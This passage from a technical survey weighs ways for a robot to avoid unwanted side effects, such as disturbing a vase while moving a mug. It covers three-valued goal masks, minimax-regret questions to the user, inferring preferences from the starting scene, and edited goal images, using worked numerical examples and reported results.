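*ShieldVLA* (2026) has a vision-language model score the safety of what the camera sees against a written rubric, and uses the scores to estimate in which situations the robot can still stay safe. It also uses the term "reachability", but to mean whether the robot can avoid unsafe states, not how many states it can still reach. The method reduced total safety cost by an average of 57% across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks. A rubric could include "don't move anything the task doesn't require", but somebody would have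 to write that rule and choose a baseline for it.

*HumanCLAW* (2026) comes closer to measuring change itself. It tests vision-language models that control a simulated human body, and measures how many movable objects the body displaces, directly or indirectly, and how far each one moves. But it uses these measurements only for evaluation. For training, the nearest match is still Ni and colleagues' 2021 robot from the previous section, which lost reward for moving objects away from their starting positions. The robot relied on a simulator to know where the objects were.

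A video model like the one in SafeDojo could in principle provide an inaction baseline as well, by predicting what the camera would see if the arm stood still. The robot could then ignore changes that would have happened anyway, such as the owner moving a vase. But the prediction would also show the mug and its shadow in their old places, so the robot would still need a way to distinguish the changes that come with moving the mug from those it should avoid.

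## How can the user or the robot settle which regions are free?

Suppose a newspaper lies between the mug and the tray. The user wants the robot to leave the vase alone but doesn't mind if it pushes the newspaper aside. A two-valued goal mask that hides both objects can't express this difference, because it gives both a 0 and the robot has to treat them alike.

### Match, keep or free

A goal mask with three values removes the ambiguity. The user labels each entry *match* (it should end up as the goal shows it), *keep* (it should end up as it was at the start) or *free* (any outcome will do). For a list of object positions, the goal cost is then

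c(s) = Σ_match wᵢ · |sᵢ − gᵢ| + Σ_keep wᵢ · |sᵢ − s₀,ᵢ|

The first sum runs over the match entries and the second over the keep entries, and wᵢ is the weight of entry i. Free entries appear in neither sum.

Suppose the planner can choose between plans A and B from the earlier examples and a new plan C. Plan A pushes the vase 12 centimetres, plan B leaves the mug 3 centimetres off target, and plan C pushes the newspaper 20 centimetres aside and puts the mug exactly on target. The tray does not move in any of them, and every weight is 1.

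| Labels | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Robot follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug match, the rest free | 0 | 3 | 0 | A or C |
| Mug match, the rest keep | 12 | 3 | 20 | B |
| Mug match, tray and vase keep, newspaper free | 12 | 3 | 0 | C |

The top two rows list the two ways to interpret a two-valued mask that shows only the mug. Neither reliably produces plan C, the plan the user wants.

If plan C weren't available, the choice between the other two plans would depend on the weight given to the vase, as it depended earlier on the vase's precision. The two plans would tie at a weight of 0.25. A user might choose 0.1 for a plastic pot and 10 for an heirloom. These weights apply only to distance, so a vase that could topple on the spot needs a second keep entry for staying upright.

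A two-valued mask can give the same result if the user can edit the goal image. The user draws the vase where it now stands and makes it visible, so that matching the goal means keeping the vase in place. Ebert and colleagues' users did this for a single point by giving a pixel on the obstacle the same start and goal position.

### What should an unmarked object mean?

Labelling everything is tedious. Suppose a table holds 40 objects, and the robot has to move one and may move three others. The user has to label 37 objects if unmarked ones are free to move, but only four if unmarked ones must stay where they are.

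Mistakes also do less harm when the default is keep. If the user forgets to mark the newspaper as free, the robot works more slowly or reports that it can't do the task, whereas with a default of free, it may break a vase that the user forgot to mark as keep. Keep therefore seems the better default for most homes, with exceptions for things that almost any task changes, such as the robot's arm and the shadows. Free would make more sense for a bin of scrap metal.

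Some recent systems state a default in words. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a benchmark in which general-purpose AI models control a robot arm, prompts the model not to push objects unless the task requires it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead uses a written constraint that names the objects to avoid. Its labelling instructions count it as a failure if a named object moves or tilts, even if the robot only pushed something else into it. A user can easily name a wine bottle, but the labels don't cover objects that nobody named, such as a vase.

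*MessyNav* (2026) uses a model to do the labelling for a real mobile robot that moves objects out of its way. The model judges whether the robot can move each object and whether it should. The answer is no if moving the object could damage it, the robot or the surroundings, or spill its contents. These criteria would protect a vase of water, but perhaps not a book left open at a particular page.

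### Asking about the uncertain ones

The robot can also ask the user which regions are free. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of a scene, such as the position of a box, into those the robot knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. Until the user answers, the robot looks for the best plan that never changes, even temporarily, any feature it must not change or is unsure about.

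Asking about every unknown feature would tire the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. It finds the best plan assuming it may change any unknown feature, and lists the ones that plan changes. It then forbids changes to different combinations of the listed features, plans again, and adds any new features those plans change. The list of relevant features is complete when no new ones appear.

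In one example, a robot has to switch something off in another room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The carpet, the door and those two boxes are relevant features, while a third box and another door are irrelevant because no best plan would change them, whatever the user said.

The robot may then ask one question about k features at once. Let Q be the features it asks about and C the unknown features that the user would in fact allow it to change. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best plan after the answer, when the robot may change only the features in both Q and C, plus those it already knew were free. The maximum regret of asking about Q is

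MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [ u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) ]

where Q′ is any other set of k features. This is the most the robot could lose by asking about Q when a different question would have been more useful. The robot picks the Q with the smallest maximum regret, which is the minimax-regret criterion.

On the table, suppose the robot needs 40 seconds if it moves nothing but the mug. Moving the newspaper cuts this to 28 seconds, moving the vase cuts it to 30, and moving both the vase and a bowl cuts it to 20. The robot may ask about two objects:

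| Robot asks about | Worst case: the user would allow only | Time after this question | Time after the best question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase and bowl | newspaper | 40 s | 28 s | 12 s |
| Vase and newspaper | vase and bowl | 30 s | 20 s | 10 s |
| Bowl and newspaper | vase and bowl | 40 s | 20 s | 20 s |

The fastest plan moves the vase and the bowl, but the robot asks about the vase and the newspaper. Asking about the vase and the bowl would help only if the user allowed the robot to move at least the vase.

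Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, where the robot didn't know which carpets it could dirty. Their algorithm always found a minimax-regret question and needed much less computing time than checking every possible question. A simpler method, which builds the question greedily, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or almost all of them. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

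They also consider "revertible" features, which may change along the way but must be back to normal at the end, much like Weld and Etzioni's *restore* condition. If the robot can close a door behind it in one extra step, it gains little by asking whether it may leave the door open. In that case their algorithm asks about the carpet, while the greedy method uses both of its questions on the door.

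The method needs a complete model of what every action changes. It also needs features that the user recognises, so "May I change patch 143?" is not a useful question. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar also warn in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) that feedback is expensive to collect and can overload people. Zhang, Durfee and Singh therefore aim, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), to ask about as few features as possible before the robot either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

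Neither approach assigns a penalty to the interruption itself. *CATWAY* (2026) does, in a prompt that has a language model decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty for asking is 1 if the instruction was fine and 2 if it was forbidden, while the penalty for carrying out a forbidden instruction is 20. If the instruction is forbidden with probability p and fine otherwise, the expected penalty is 20p for going ahead and 1 + p for asking, so asking is better once p exceeds 1/19, or about 5%. With penalties like these, a robot that is 90% sure it may move the vase should still ask.

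### Reading preferences from the starting scene

The scene itself also gives some information about which regions are free. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Nobody has to tell you not to knock it down, because someone clearly took a lot of trouble to build it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into an algorithm. They assume that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for T steps before the robot arrives. The reward of a state is θ · f(s), where f(s) is a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ says how much Alice likes or dislikes each one. For any θ, the robot can work out how likely Alice was to leave the room as it now is, by adding up all the histories that could have led there:

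p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

The model assumes that Alice usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot looks for the θ that makes the current scene most likely, with a mild preference for small values, and then adds the task:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_task

In a simplified example, Alice has walked past a vase ten times. On each walk, she had a 20% chance of knocking it over if she didn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she did. The chance that it is still standing is therefore 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% if she doesn't care and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% if she does. If the robot initially considered both equally likely, seeing the vase intact makes it about 89% sure that she cares.

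The main test was a gridworld in which Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, with a vase on the shortest path. A robot that followed only the stated task broke the vase, while one that also used the inferred preferences went around it. Robots with either of two penalties from the previous section also went around the vase. One penalty was for any change to the starting features, and the other was based on relative reachability.

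Inference did better than both penalties when Alice wanted something to change. In another gridworld, a toy train would stop unless someone gave it a new battery, and the stated task again covered only the door. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using the battery. The robot that inferred preferences saw a running train and one battery missing, concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the other battery. It also concluded that she disliked batteries, because that would explain the missing one equally well.

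The inference method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could infer nothing from its survival and broke it. With either penalty, the robot left the vase intact in that test. It also did so with the inference method once it no longer assumed that it knew where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then led past the vase.

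Shah and colleagues' formula suggests when an untidy room would mislead the robot, though they didn't test this case directly. Suppose a guest knocked the vase on its side an hour ago and Alice hasn't been back since. If the robot assumes that she has had plenty of time to stand it up, it will infer that she doesn't mind, or even that she likes it that way. The robot made a similar error in a test where two apples in a basket suggested that Alice wanted apples picked. When it assumed that she had been there much longer than she had, it inferred that she cared less about them. The same wrong assumption does no harm when the vase is intact, because surviving for longer is stronger evidence that somebody was careful.

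A tidy room can mislead the robot too. The mug at the left edge of the table is part of the starting scene, just like the vase, so the robot may infer that Alice likes it there. The weight λ has to be large enough to override that inference about the mug, but small enough to keep the preference about the vase. Shah and colleagues tuned λ by hand, and suggest that a robot could instead ask Alice about such conflicts.

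### Completing the picture

An image editor can turn the current view into a complete goal image, with the mug in its new place and everything else copied, so no region needs to be hidden. To match the copied regions, the robot has to leave them unchanged.

Chatterjee and colleagues' system, described earlier, guides the editor with two masks, one for the object's old place and one for its new place. Its training penalty for changes outside them is

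L_static = (1/n) · ‖ (Î − I₀) ⊙ (1 − M) ‖²

where Î is the generated image, I₀ is the current view, M covers both places, and n is the number of values in the image.

To test such images, Chatterjee and colleagues gave them to existing policies on CALVIN, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. One of the policies came from Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GR-MG*, and takes a written instruction as well as a goal image. These are its success rates with different versions of one image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext:

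| Version of the editor | One task | Five tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Without the mask for the new place | 60.1% | 3.5% |
| Without either mask | 50.7% | 1.1% |
| Before any extra training | 50.3% | 2.6% |

The policy succeeded 73.6% of the time on single tasks when given a real picture of the finished task, so the complete system came very close to the best possible result. The mask for the new place made the biggest difference. The pattern was the same with a second editor, where single-task success fell from 71.8% to 63.5% without that mask and to 60.0% without either mask.

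These results show that telling the editor where the object should go helps. They are much weaker evidence about copying, because no version drops only the copying penalty and the scores don't include whether the robot disturbed anything else. Across nine image generators, success depended mainly on whether the image showed the right object in the right place. How often a generator moved, removed or invented other objects predicted success less strongly and less consistently.

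The editor makes mistakes of its own. In one case, it drew a magenta block where a blue block had just been. In another, it drew a cloth as a see-through double exposure of its old and new shapes. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that their system can alter nearby objects in the picture more than an editor that changes very little.

### When the copied vase has no effect

Copying the vase perfectly into the goal image protects the real vase only if the robot's policy or goal cost uses that part of the image. A planner with a whole-image cost uses it, and gives the vase more weight the more of the image it fills. The difference mask in DDP-WM discards exactly the regions that the editor copied, including the vase.

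For learned policies, the answer depends on training. Chatterjee and colleagues trained a third policy that could follow a goal image, a written instruction or both. Its success ranged from 15.6% to 35.6% across image generators with the image alone, but only from 45.3% to 49.3% with the instruction as well, so the policy made little use of the image when it also had the instruction. Adding the instruction improved the robot's performance, but if the policy hardly uses the mug in the image, it probably doesn't use the vase either.

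Li and colleagues' policy relies on both the goal image and the text. In their own simulated tests, it completed an average of 4.04 out of five tasks in a row, compared with 3.42 for a version without the goal image and 3.46 for one without the text. They included the text partly so that the robot could cope with a wrong goal image. This helps when the editor invents an object, but it also means that the policy can disregard a vase that the editor copied correctly.

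*GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy the current view and the difference between the goal image's features and the current view's. While the vase stands where the goal shows it, the difference in that region is close to zero, apart from small shifts that an encoder can introduce. Once the robot has knocked the vase over, the difference becomes large. As with a difference mask, the goal provides little warning beforehand, so the policy would need to have learned from its training data to steer round vases.

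Both methods have worked on real robot arms. Li and colleagues' policy raised success from 68.7% to 78.1% in familiar settings and from 44.4% to 60.6% in unfamiliar ones, across 58 tasks. In Fang and colleagues' tests, with 30 trials per task and setting, adding goal images raised success from 56.7% to 71.7% on one task and from 36.7% to 43.3% on another. Neither group reports what happened to the other objects on the table. Fang and colleagues found that their image editor tended to lose secondary objects without a step that carries over the structure of the current view. If the editor lost a vase, a policy that followed the image closely would have a goal state without the vase.

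### Choosing between them

| Method | What the user has to do | Typical failure | Evidence from real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued mask | label the exceptions to a default | a forgotten label | Ebert and colleagues' obstacle test, for single pixels |
| Asking | answer a few questions | too many questions, or ones the user can't interpret | none from Zhang and colleagues, who used simulated grids |
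| Inferring | nothing | mistaking a mess for a preference | none from Shah and colleagues, who used gridworlds |
| Completed goal image | give an instruction and ideally check the picture | a faulty copy, or a policy that ignores it | higher task success, but no count of disturbed objects |

The methods that require the least effort from the user have the weakest evidence behind them. Inference requires no effort from the user, but it needs a full model of the room and a good guess about how long people have been in it. Completed goal images have the best results on real robots, but only for completing the requested task. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another option that needs no labels, in which the user rearranges the room before the robot starts. This may well be the quickest solution if there is only one vase to protect.

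The methods could also be combined. A robot could assume that unmarked objects should stay as they are, check which of them a faster plan would move, and use the starting scene to judge how likely the owner is to object. It would then ask only about objects where it is unsure and where moving them would save enough time to justify a question. Before moving anything, the robot could also show an edited picture of the expected result, and most people would notice at once if the vase were missing. But they couldn't tell from the picture if the robot planned to swing a full vase over a laptop and put it back, because the finished table would look the same.
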